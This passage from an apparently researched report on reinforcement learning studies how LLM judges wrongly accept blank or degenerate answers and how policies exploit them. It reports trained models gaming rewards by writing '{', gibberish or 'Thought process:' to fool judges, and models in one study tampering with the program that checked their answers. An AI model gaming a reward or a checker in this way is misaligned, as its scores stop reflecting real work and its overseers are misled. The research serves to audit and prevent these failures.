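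| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | All ten responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 76.8% | 82.9% | 88.5% | 92.4% | 95.1% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.7% | 57.2% | 89.0% | 70.0% | 17.9% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.8% | 17.1% | 14.4% | 23.8% | 3.1% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 25.5% | 35.9% | 29.0% | 3.9% | 14.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 17.2% | 8.5% | 0.4% | 6.0% |
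| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.0% | 3.9% | 14.8% | 57.7% | 56.2% | 12.4% |
| General-Verifier, trained for grading | 26.7% | 28.6% | 53.4% | 66.8% | 50.5% | 9.7% |
| Multi-sub RM, trained for grading | 0.2% | 11.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% |

How often a judge accepts a contentless response varies widely between benchmarks. Claude 4 Sonnet never accepted a blank space on the multi-subject set but accepted it on more than half of the MATH and AIME problems. The rate also varies widely with the exact response. On MATH, General-Verifier accepted a blank space 66.8% of the time and a full stop only 1.3% of the time.

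Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the weakness. On VerifyBench, Yan and colleagues' set of 2,000 responses, LLaMA3-70B was right 92.5% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 94.3%. Those responses are real attempts at the questions, so a judge can do well without having to reject a blank.

The judges in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so their rates don't describe current models, but the problem persists. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports an audit in which Qwen3.6-35B, a model released in 2026, accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of mathematics problems.

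### Why would a judge accept a blank?

Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes as judges and found that larger ones weren't always better at rejecting contentless responses. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest, but its verdicts barely agreed with GPT-4o's, which made it nearly useless as a judge. The false-positive rate rose at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

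The researchers suggest that the largest models solve the problem themselves. Such a judge would work out its own answer, compare it with the reference and output YES if they match, without checking the response. The researchers offer this only as a hypothesis because they noticed Claude 4 doing it occasionally but rarely saw it in other models.

The test removed the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, so the judge couldn't solve the problem itself. The table gives the average false-positive rate for the ten responses.

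| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | Qwen2.5-72B, without | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | Qwen2.5-7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

Removing the question nearly eliminated the mistake in mathematics, as the hypothesis predicts. But the 72B model still accepted half of the contentless responses on NaturalReasoning, even though it could not have been solving a problem it hadn't been shown. The test covers only two models from one family. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving out the question when grading mathematics but advise caution elsewhere, because a judge may need the question to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

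Another of their experiments supports the hypothesis more strongly than the paper suggests. They asked four judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, and took the majority verdict from five attempts. This was meant to make the judges more reliable, but it often made them less reliable on easy problems.

| Judge | GSM8K, immediate verdict | GSM8K, reasoning first | AIME, immediate verdict | AIME, reasoning first |
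|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% | 87.6% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% | 95.5% | 54.0% | 38.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 79.1% | 77.9% | 82.0% | 7.9% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 83.4% | 96.7% | 89.1% | 57.4% |

When the judges reasoned first, all four accepted contentless responses far more often on school problems than on olympiad problems. A judge that solves the problem and then grades its own answer would produce this pattern, because it would reach the reference answer more often on easy problems. If so, Qwen2.5-7B jumped from 12.8% to 87.6% because the extra reasoning helped it find the solution.

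Self-solving is a less convincing explanation for the LLaMA models' immediate verdicts. They accepted contentless responses about as often on AIME as on GSM8K, and it is hard to believe they could solve olympiad problems without writing out their working.

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested how language-model judges grade trivia answers when every answer is "Yes" or every answer is "Sure". Llama-2 70B accepted many of these answers, although its verdicts on ordinary answers agreed fairly well with people's. The judges were better at rejecting answers that just repeated the question.

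Thakur and colleagues suggest that a judge can compare a wrong name with the right one, but when the answer has nothing to do with the question, the judge may mistakenly evaluate the reference answer, which is correct. They say this needs further research. This explanation would account for a judge that accepts blanks at every level of difficulty, since the reference answer is always in the prompt.

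The same study found that most judges were lenient when they failed to apply the grading criteria. Thakur and colleagues modelled each judge as sometimes giving the right verdict and otherwise guessing. When guessing, Llama-2 70B chose "correct" an estimated 99% of the time, Llama-3 70B 90% and GPT-4 Turbo 69%. A judge with this bias would tend to accept a blank answer when it couldn't identify what to compare.

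### A wider collection of degenerate answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested 13 types of degenerate answer on 471 mathematics problems. They started with lone symbols and gibberish, which a model had produced in one of their training runs, then added types such as fake grading verdicts and text disguised as web code. For each problem, they randomly drew one example of each type.

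The last column of the table covers answers that claim to be correct without giving any result, such as "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems".

| Judge | Lone symbols | Gibberish | Bare claim of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.4% | 5.5% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7% | 9.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, trained for grading | 29.5% | 10.6% | 27.6% |
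| General-Verifier, trained for grading | 5.9% | 18.1% | 28.5% |
| xVerify-3B, trained for grading | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% |

Qwen2.5-72B accepted lone symbols on only 0.4% of problems in Huang and colleagues' tests, but accepted a colon on 86.6% of MATH problems in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The prompts probably explain most of the difference. For judges without special training, Huang and colleagues describe a simpler prompt that leaves out the question and asks the judge to reject nonsensical answers. Either change could have lowered the acceptance rate, and the two studies don't show which mattered more.

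Even with the simpler prompt, one judge, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, still accepted lone symbols 44.4% of the time. That prompt left out the problems, so the judge can't have been solving them.

Huang and colleagues distinguish verifiers that write out their reasoning from those, like xVerify, that give only a verdict. They argue that a misleading answer can steer the written reasoning toward the wrong conclusion, while verdict-only verifiers have no written reasoning to steer. They also suggest that training a model only to separate right from wrong answers teaches it to ignore irrelevant features of the text.

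Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that training a judge for grading matters more than having it skip written reasoning. LLaMA3-70B also gave only a verdict in their main test, and it was the worst judge. General-Verifier and other judges that were trained for grading but wrote out their reasoning still made many mistakes. The reliable judges, xVerify and Multi-sub RM, were both trained for grading and gave their verdicts directly. The judges also differ in other ways, including their training data, so this comparison is only suggestive.

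Fixed rules are a safer way to reject blanks in mathematics. Huang and colleagues found that, in most of their tests, over 99% of the answers accepted by three popular rule-based checkers were correct. The checkers also rejected many correct answers, particularly those in an unusual format. A common compromise is to apply the rules first and send only the rejected answers to an LLM judge. This recovers some of the correct answers, but it also sends the judge every blank the rules rejected, and the judge may accept them.

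### Training a judge to reject contentless responses

Zhao and colleagues fixed the problem by adding contentless answers to a judge's training data. They drew 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded responses, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. One answer was reduced to a statement that solving the problem requires finding the mode, median and average of some donations. They labelled all 20,000 truncated answers as wrong, added them to the original data and trained two Qwen2.5 models on the combined set.

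The resulting judges almost never accepted a contentless response. The 7B version had an average false-positive rate of 0.1%, and its highest rate for any single response on any benchmark was 2.9%. The figures for the 32B version were 0.8% and 5.4%. None of the ten test responses was in the added data, so the models had learned to reject blanks and punctuation marks from examples that were full sentences.

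Most of the improvement came from training on the original 160,000 graded responses. Multi-sub RM, which started from the same 7B model and was trained on those responses alone, had an average false-positive rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model. Adding the 20,000 examples reduced the remaining mistakes, especially on NaturalReasoning, where the false-positive rate for a blank space fell from 11.5% to 0.1%.

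Training a judge to reject bad responses could make it reject correct ones too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, cites a mathematics reward model that accepted only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The repaired 7B judge showed no sign of this problem. Its agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.90, practically the same as Multi-sub RM's 0.91. It scored slightly lower than Multi-sub RM on VerifyBench (94.5% against 95.0%) and slightly higher on the harder version (84.4% against 82.5%).

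However, the comparison with human graders used answers from a model that was asked to show its reasoning, so it doesn't show how the repaired judge treats a correct answer with no working, such as a bare "42". All the added examples were incomplete responses labelled as wrong, so the judge might have learned to reject any response that stops early. Testing it on one-word correct answers would show whether it did.

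### Empty strings in reward models and translation metrics

The important measure for a scalar reward model is how a blank response ranks against other replies to the same prompt. None of the experiments described so far compares an empty string with ordinary answers this way.

The indirect evidence is mixed. The end-of-text marker scored near the top in one of Christian and colleagues' reward models, but it was compared only with other single tokens. The curve fitted to HH-RLHF scores suggests that a blank response would score low, but that dataset probably contains few nearly empty replies.

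An empty response has no last token from which a reward model can compute a score, so the score must come from the end of the prompt or from a marker that the software adds to every reply. A blank response could therefore score very differently depending on the prompt.

Something similar happens in COMET, a widely used metric for machine translation. Like a reward model, COMET is a pretrained language model with an added layer that outputs a number. Its input is the source sentence, the translation and usually a human reference translation. It is trained on human ratings rather than preference pairs, so its scores have a fixed meaning. They normally fall between 0 and 1, and a translation that preserves none of the meaning should get 0.

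In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored a translation system on test sets from 2023, then replaced its translations with empty strings. They also tried unrelated sentences written by people, both intact and with their words shuffled.

| Text scored as the translation | English–German | English–Chinese | German–English | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
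| Real translation | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.855 | 0.803 |
| Empty string | 0.335 | 0.392 | 0.353 | 0.374 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.373 | 0.434 | 0.334 | 0.350 |
| Unrelated sentence, words shuffled | 0.244 | 0.419 | 0.264 | 0.347 |

An empty string scored about as high as a fluent but unrelated sentence. It outscored the system's translation for only 21 of 12,861 sentences across eight language pairs.

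The undeserved credit matters more in averages. Suppose an English–German system leaves a tenth of its sentences blank and otherwise translates as well as the one in the table. Its average COMET score would be about 0.79, or about 0.75 if the blanks were scored at zero. Zouhar and colleagues recommend setting the score of every empty translation to zero before averaging.

COMET gives empty translations some credit, and one proposed explanation is that its training data probably contained none. The scores also varied with the source sentence, although an empty translation is equally bad whatever the source. Both observations are consistent with a reward model that was never trained on blank responses.

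A version of COMET that works without a reference translation is closer to a reward model, which doesn't have a reference answer either. Its average score for empty German–English translations was 0.537, compared with 0.794 for real ones, and the empty string scored higher for 8 of 550 sentences. If reward models behave the same way, they will usually rank a blank last. But translation metrics and reward models learn from different kinds of data, so this is a guess that needs testing.

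### Accepting a blank is different from preferring brevity

A judge that accepts a blank response has failed to check whether it contains an answer. This is different from preferring brevity, which means giving a higher score to the shorter of two answers that both contain what the user needs. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a blank and a full correct solution would both earn a reward of 1 if the judge accepted them, so the judge wouldn't be favouring either.

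Response length doesn't predict the acceptance rate. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted a comma 0.3% of the time, a blank space 35.9% and "Let's solve this problem step by step." 53.6%. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted wordy claims of correctness more often than single symbols.

The same model can also favour detail in one task and accept blank answers in another. Zou and colleagues found that GPT-4o strongly favoured the more informative answer when it compared answers to questions about images. Comparing two answers highlights what one of them lacks, whereas a verifier is given only one response and a reference answer that already contains all the information.

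A simple test could show whether a judge prefers brevity or fails to check for content. The judge would grade three replies to "What is the capital of France?", which are "Paris", a correct paragraph about Paris, and a blank. A judge that prefers brevity would rank "Paris" first and the blank last, while one that fails to check for content would mark all three as correct.

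## When does training find a short output that scores well?

A scoring error has no effect on training until the policy writes a response that benefits from it. A judge might accept a lone "{" as the answer to most mathematics problems, but a policy that never writes "{" will never earn a reward for it. In a 2026 experiment with planted patterns, the policy first exploited whichever pattern earned the most undeserved rewards at the start of training. It did so only on hard problems, where few correct answers were also earning rewards. The experiment used one small policy and responses with no content, so it is weaker evidence about large models and about short answers that are correct.

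### Exposure

One of the reward models that Christian and colleagues studied gave "Sports bra" its highest score as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is. A policy would hardly ever write that answer, so training with this reward model would probably never reinforce it.

Lyu and colleagues combine how often a policy writes a pattern and how often the judge accepts it in a quantity called exposure:

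exposure = N × p × FPR

N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share of the policy's responses that follow the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate on those responses. Exposure is therefore the average number of undeserved rewards given to those responses per step at the start of training.

Their runs used 256 responses per step. If the policy writes "{" 4% of the time, about 10 responses per step consist of it. A judge that accepts "{" 63% of the time rewards about 6.5 of them, while a judge that accepts it 13% of the time rewards about 1.3. The lowest exposure (rewarded responses per step) at which the policy exploited any pattern in the main runs was 1.92, so the policy would probably exploit the first judge's error but not the second's. If the policy wrote "{" only 1% of the time, even the first judge would reward only about 1.6 responses per step, which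 is also below 1.92.

### Planting 14 patterns in a small policy

Lyu and colleagues used the 13 families of degenerate answers in Huang and colleagues' collection and added a fourteenth, made up of openers such as "Thought process:". They chose one string to represent each family. Most of the strings are short, such as "{", "True" or "C'est correct", but the gibberish string has 1,000 random characters. They measured how often seven judges accepted each string as the answer to 471 mathematics problems.

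The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote any of these patterns on its own. The researchers therefore took 2,000 of its correct answers, replaced some with the 14 strings, and fine-tuned it on the result. Each string made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They made three versions of the policy and rotated the percentages so that every string appeared once at each, regardless of how readily the judges accepted it.

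Before training, they sampled each version 4,000 times on each set of problems and recorded how often it wrote each pattern (its exposure). They then trained the policy with GRPO for 300 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight responses to each. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and a separate rule-based checker identified the wrong answers. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when wrong answers that followed it and fooled the judge had risen, as a share of all outputs, by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

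Of the 36 main runs, 24 tested four judges on hard and easy problems with all three versions of the policy, nine tested three more judges on hard problems, and three used a policy without planted patterns.

| Judge | Examples of strings it accepted | Planted runs on hard problems with exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | "{" (63%), "Thought process:" (61%) | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | "{" (13%), "Thought process:" (37%) | 1 of 3 |
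| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | A bare claim of correctness (90%) | 3 of 3 |
| xVerify-0.5B | No string above 0.4% | 0 of 3 |
| General-Verifier, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen2.5-7B: "Thought process:" (86%); Qwen3.6-35B: "{" (84.7%) | 5 of 9 in total |

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems with planted patterns. It exploited none in the 12 runs on easy problems or the three runs without planted patterns.

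### Which pattern the policy exploited first

In all 12 runs with exploitation, the first pattern to take hold was the one of the 14 with the highest exposure, which is a pattern's false-positive rate multiplied by how often the policy produces it. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs and was the policy's most frequent in only two. In five runs, it ranked first on neither measure.

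The false-positive rate still helped predict whether a policy would exploit a pattern at all. Lyu and colleagues measured how often each score ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one, where guessing would give 0.5. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, exposure reached 0.974, the false-positive rate 0.937 and the policy's rate of writing the pattern 0.847. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers reached only 0.379, worse than guessing. Exposure only narrowly beat the false-positive rate here, partly because many patterns hardly ever fooled the judge and were easy to rule out.

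Six more runs tested exposure when its two factors pointed to different patterns. The researchers planted only two patterns in each policy, and together these made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. In all six runs, exposure identified the pattern that the policy exploited first. The table shows one policy from each of the three pairs.

| Judge | Pattern | Policy writes it | Judge accepts it | Exposure | Exploited first? |
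|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | No |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirmed the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Bare claim of correctness | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Bare claim of correctness | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

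Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted the bare claim of correctness equally often with both of its policies. The claim ranked behind another pattern for the policy that seldom wrote it, but ranked first for the policy that wrote it more than twice as often.

Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the step at which the first exploited pattern appeared was about 280 divided by that pattern's exposure, or around step 40 for an exposure of 6.5. By then, these patterns had received between 234 and 804 rewards. This suggests that training begins to exploit a pattern after a few hundred rewards, so the pattern that receives them fastest is exploited first.

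These results may explain a puzzling finding from Huang and colleagues. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B into a more accurate verifier, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B. A policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier but not the original model, although the original had also accepted many degenerate answers in tests. They suggested that their policies weren't strong enough to exploit the original.

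Lyu and colleagues trained the same three policies against both judges. All three exploited the fine-tuned judge, but only one exploited its predecessor. The predecessor accepted "{" about a fifth as often as the fine-tuned judge and "Thought process:" about three-fifths as often, so it rewarded most patterns less often. Its exposure exceeded 1.92 only for the policy that exploited it. A policy doesn't need to be more capable to exploit such a judge if it already writes a suitable pattern often enough.

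### Why hard problems matter

GRPO compares each response with the other responses to the same problem, so the value of a reward depends on how many of the others earned one too. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of eight responses, giving 1 to each accepted response and 0 to the rest. The average reward is q, so an accepted response is 1 − q above average. The standard deviation of the eight rewards is √(8q(1 − q)/7). Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the advantage, which determines how strongly the update favours the response:

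advantage of an accepted response = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

The same steps give −√(7q / (8(1 − q))) for a rejected response.

| Accepted out of eight | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |

On a hard problem, the policy might produce seven genuine attempts that fail and one "{" that the judge wrongly accepts. The "{" gets an advantage of 2.47, and the update makes the seven attempts less likely. On an easy problem with five correct answers and one accepted "{", each of the six gets an advantage of 0.54, so the update reinforces each of the five correct answers as much as the "{". If the judge accepts all eight responses or rejects all eight, every response has an advantage of zero.

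In the first ten steps, the judges that policies could exploit accepted 19% to 23% of responses on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. At those rates, an accepted exploit's advantage is about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. With the first four judges, policies exploited a pattern in seven of the 12 hard runs and in none of the matching easy runs. The judges were no easier to fool on hard problems, accepting 14.7% of the degenerate responses in both sets.

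Dividing by the standard deviation explains only part of the gap. Dr. GRPO, the variant without the division, would still give an accepted response an advantage of 0.875 when it is the only one accepted in a group of eight, and 0.25 when six of the eight are accepted. The division also increases the weight of very easy problems. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), a problem that the policy solves either 5% or 95% of the time gets more than twice the weight of one it solves half the time. On easy problems, though, the large advantages are negative and go to the rare rejected answers, so they don't help an exploit that the judge accepts.

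A pattern also has to do better than the policy's average response. Lyu and colleagues adjust exposure for this by replacing the false-positive rate with:

(FPR − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀))

Here q₀ is the share of the untrained policy's responses that the judge accepts. A pattern with a false-positive rate of 63% has an adjusted score of about 1.03 when q₀ is 21%, but about −0.02 when q₀ is 64%. Writing the pattern earns much more reward than an average attempt in the first case and slightly less in the second. On easy problems, the policy never adopted patterns with exposures as high as 9.4. The adjusted score ranked exploited patterns above unexploited ones more reliably than exposure did (0.993 against 0.974).

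The one weakness in the evidence on difficulty is that the hard and easy sets drew on two collections of problems in different proportions, and the researchers didn't train on sets from a single collection. But the gap in acceptance rates remained when they looked at only one collection.

Easy tasks offer less protection against exploits when an exploit adds to the reward for doing the task. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to follow writing instructions, with a secret bonus for using the word "silver". The word appeared in half the responses after 38 steps when the instructions were almost impossible to satisfy, after 47 when the model satisfied them from the start, and after 77 when it could gradually improve at following seven instructions. Once every response earns full marks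 for the task, only "silver" can make one score higher than another. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, a correct answer already earned the maximum reward, so an exploit couldn't earn more.

A scalar reward model has no such maximum, so it may behave more like the "silver" experiment. If all eight answers to an easy question are correct and the reward model gives short ones slightly higher scores, GRPO will favour the short ones. None of these experiments tested this.

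### After the first exploit

Blocking one exploit may only lead the policy to another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four training runs with a fixed rule that always rejected one pattern, and the policy still exploited a pattern in every run. When the rule blocked the pattern that had originally taken hold first, another took hold only 10 or 20 steps later than the first had. The pattern with the highest exposure was the first to take hold in three of the four runs, while the pattern with the highest false-positive rate was first in none. In the fourth run, the pattern with the highest exposure was a fake system notice. It didn't spread because the judge accepted it 30% of the time, barely more often than the policy's ordinary responses (26%).

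A second exploit can also replace the first. In three of the four runs where the planted pattern with the lower false-positive rate came first, the other pattern took hold 10 to 130 steps later and had replaced it by step 300. Once most responses in a group are "{", a response has to fool the judge more often than "{" does to score above average. "Thought process:" did, and the policy was still writing it occasionally.

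The patterns that took over in these three runs had starting exposures of 0.89 to 1.46. A pattern with a starting exposure below 1.92 can therefore still take over, even in the same experiment.

### Patterns that nobody planted

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns because the original policy rarely wrote them. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses fell in any of the 14 families. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the total exposure would have been below 0.03, about one-seventieth of the lowest exposure at which a pattern took hold. The three runs without planted patterns led to no exploitation in 300 steps. The experiment therefore shows which planted pattern a policy exploits first, but not how often exploitation arises without planting.

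Longer, larger training runs do find short outputs that score well without researchers planting them. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model against R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, which graded the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. As a check, they periodically had GPT-4o grade the model's answers to 1,000 training problems. After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades fell. Most of the exploits were single characters such as "{" or long stretches of gibberish. Zhao and colleagues' policy, which learned to write only "Thought Process:", is another unplanted case.

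The number of responses may explain much of the difference. Huang and colleagues generated 8,192 responses per iteration, or about 3.7 million over 450 iterations, while each of Lyu and colleagues' runs generated 76,800. A pattern that occurs once in 10,000 responses would appear about 370 times among the 3.7 million and about eight times among the 76,800, even if training didn't make it more common. The figure of 1.92 can't be applied to Huang and colleagues' runs, because the experiments used different policies and each reward has less influence on an update when the batch is larger.

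Prime Intellect's results also suggest that rare patterns spread slowly but can still become common. The company rewarded the same small model for using a particular word in stories about an ancient forest. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories before training and in half of them after 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when training ended at step 100. Using the word always earned the reward, the equivalent of a 100% false-positive rate.

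Fine-tuning can teach a model a pattern by accident. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), language models could earn a reward either by solving an arithmetic puzzle or by tampering with the program that checked the answer. Only two of eight models learned to tamper from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which contained tampering. Of these models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B tampered in over 96% of their final test responses, but Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever did. Blank or unfinished replies in fine-tuning data could plausibly have the same effect if the judge accepts them, but the experiment tested only tampering.

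Training may also find a pattern sooner if good answers tend to have it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus to an LLM judge's score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as praising itself. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. The researchers suspect that the features in the other two settings were too rare for the policy to find in time. Exploitation tended to start sooner when good answers already had the feature more often than bad ones. A habit such as opening with the answer might therefore spread sooner than a lone bracket, because good answers often have it.

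Exposure is less reliable for comparing runs with different training settings. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) analysed 325 runs on programming problems and found that a policy that cheated more often at the start could take longer to cheat in half its responses. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem all affected the timing. Putting easy problems first led to earlier cheating than many other orderings did, possibly because it concentrated the hard problems, where correct answers are rare, at the end. Lyu and colleagues kept these settings fixed, which made it easier to isolate the effect of exposure.

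### How newer judges fared

Lyu and colleagues also audited two judges released in 2026. The only string that Qwen3.6-35B often wrongly accepted was "{". It accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2% of problems and a fake system notice on 0.6%. One such error can be enough for training to exploit, since a policy that wrote "{" 4% of the time would earn about 8.7 undeserved rewards per step from this judge. Lyu and colleagues predicted no exploitation for the policy that had "{" at the lowest dose, 0.3%, and none occurred.

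The judge Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and "True" on 0.4%, and never accepted any of the other 12 strings. Even the policy that wrote these patterns most often would have had an exposure below 0.17, so the researchers didn't train against this judge.

This is encouraging, but both judges used Huang and colleagues' simpler prompt, and the rates could be very different with another prompt. The tests also covered only 14 strings, and others might still fool Qwen3.8-27B.

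The older xVerify models also avoided the problem during training. No policy exploited the 0.5B version in Lyu and colleagues' runs. Huang and colleagues trained a policy against the 3B version, whose rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout.

### What to measure before training

An audit should start by measuring the judge's false-positive rate on a range of short and contentless responses, using the same prompt and settings as in training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) automates this step for rule-based verifiers by generating flawed answers and comparing the verifier's decisions with those of a stricter one. Lyu and colleagues found that the exact string matters, because a judge's false-positive rate for a single string could differ by up to 67 percentage points from its average for the whole family of strings.

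The audit also needs to measure how often the policy writes each pattern. The samples should be responses to the training problems from the version of the policy that will enter reinforcement learning, because fine-tuning can change the rate. Scoring the same samples with the judge can show how often it accepts the policy's ordinary responses, and therefore whether a pattern would have an advantage over them.

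Runs that generate more responses per step need more samples to check for a pattern. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 samples, its true rate is probably below 0.075%. With 256 responses per step, that rate would produce an average of about 0.19 occurrences per step. With the 8,192 responses per iteration that Huang and colleagues used, it could produce about six per iteration, so 4,000 samples would be too few to rule the pattern out.

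Rates much lower than this are hard to estimate. In *reward hacking indicators*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI tried to estimate them for cheating on programming problems. The researchers started the model's reasoning with text that made cheating more likely, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. Early in training, their estimates were between 100 and 100,000 times too low, because most of the early cheating followed ordinary reasoning and looked accidental. The trend in the estimates still predicted which kinds of cheating would become common, but the test was easy and used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

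Repeating the measurements during training is worthwhile because a second pattern can replace the first. Reading a sample of the highest-scoring responses would also help, since an audit only covers patterns that somebody has thought of.

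## Which training rewards push a model to say too little?

Some rewards favour short outputs even when no judge mistakes them for good answers. A length penalty does this directly. Rewards for correct formatting, factual precision or harmlessness can do it indirectly, because a model can often earn them by writing less. In small experiments, such rewards have removed useful reasoning along with padding, and a few runs ended with outputs of only a handful of tokens. Much of the evidence concerns the reasoning a model writes before its answer rather than the answer itself.

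### Length penalties on correct answers

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens of working, and every token costs time and money. A reward for correctness alone does nothing to discourage this. As Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, point out, it pays the same for a correct answer of 50 tokens as for one of 2,000. Developers therefore often reduce the reward for longer answers. One version is:

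R = accuracy × (1 − a × sigmoid(z))

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value z is how many standard deviations longer the answer is than the average correct answer to the same problem. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns z into a number between 0 and 1. The coefficient a sets the strength of the penalty and is 0.4 in the table.

| Answer | z | Reward |
|---|---|---|
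| Correct, one standard deviation shorter than average | −1 | 0.89 |
| Correct, average length | 0 | 0.80 |
| Correct, one standard deviation longer than average | 1 | 0.71 |
| Wrong, any length | – | 0 |

Every correct answer earns more than 0.6, so a wrong answer can't outscore a correct one by being short. But a policy can still earn more on average by giving shorter answers that are sometimes wrong. For example, a long solution that is always right earns 0.71. A short solution that earns 0.89 when right earns more on average if it is right more than about 79% of the time.

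The formula also has no target length. Correct answers of 90, 100 and 110 tokens get the same rewards as correct answers of 900, 1,000 and 1,100, so the shortest in the group always gets the highest reward, however short they all become. On an easy problem that every attempt solves, only length can make one reward higher than another. The accuracy check depends only on the result, so an explanation that doesn't help the model reach the right answer just lowers the reward.

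A simpler penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token from the reward for a correct answer. At 0.0001 per token, a correct answer of 500 tokens earns 0.95 and one of 5,000 earns 0.5. Correct answers to hard problems usually need more tokens, so they lose the most reward. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often lowers performance, and that one of two causes is that the penalty doesn't match the problem's difficulty.

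Some shortening can improve accuracy. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares three models trained with several kinds of length control at different strengths. Accuracy rose with length up to a point and then fell. As outputs grew, the model's most common answer to a problem kept getting more accurate, but individual attempts differed from it more often. The best penalty strength varied by method and model, so a setting that removes unnecessary text from one model's outputs may remove needed reasoning from another's.

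### Why the shortest wrong answer can win

Developers also have a reason to shorten wrong answers, since models can waste many tokens on them. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that on AIME 2024 olympiad problems, DeepSeek-R1-7B averaged 245 reasoning steps in correct answers and 736 in wrong ones. But if a length penalty also applies to wrong answers, a model can get a higher reward by failing in fewer tokens.

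One reward that Lee and colleagues tested is c − 0.3 × ℓ/L, where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the answer's length and L is the maximum length, 8,192 tokens. The table applies this reward to an invented group of four wrong answers, then repeats the calculation with a weight much smaller than 0.3. The last column gives the GRPO advantage.

| Length of wrong answer (tokens) | Reward, weight 0.3 | Reward, weight 0.01 | Advantage with either weight |
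|---|---|---|---|
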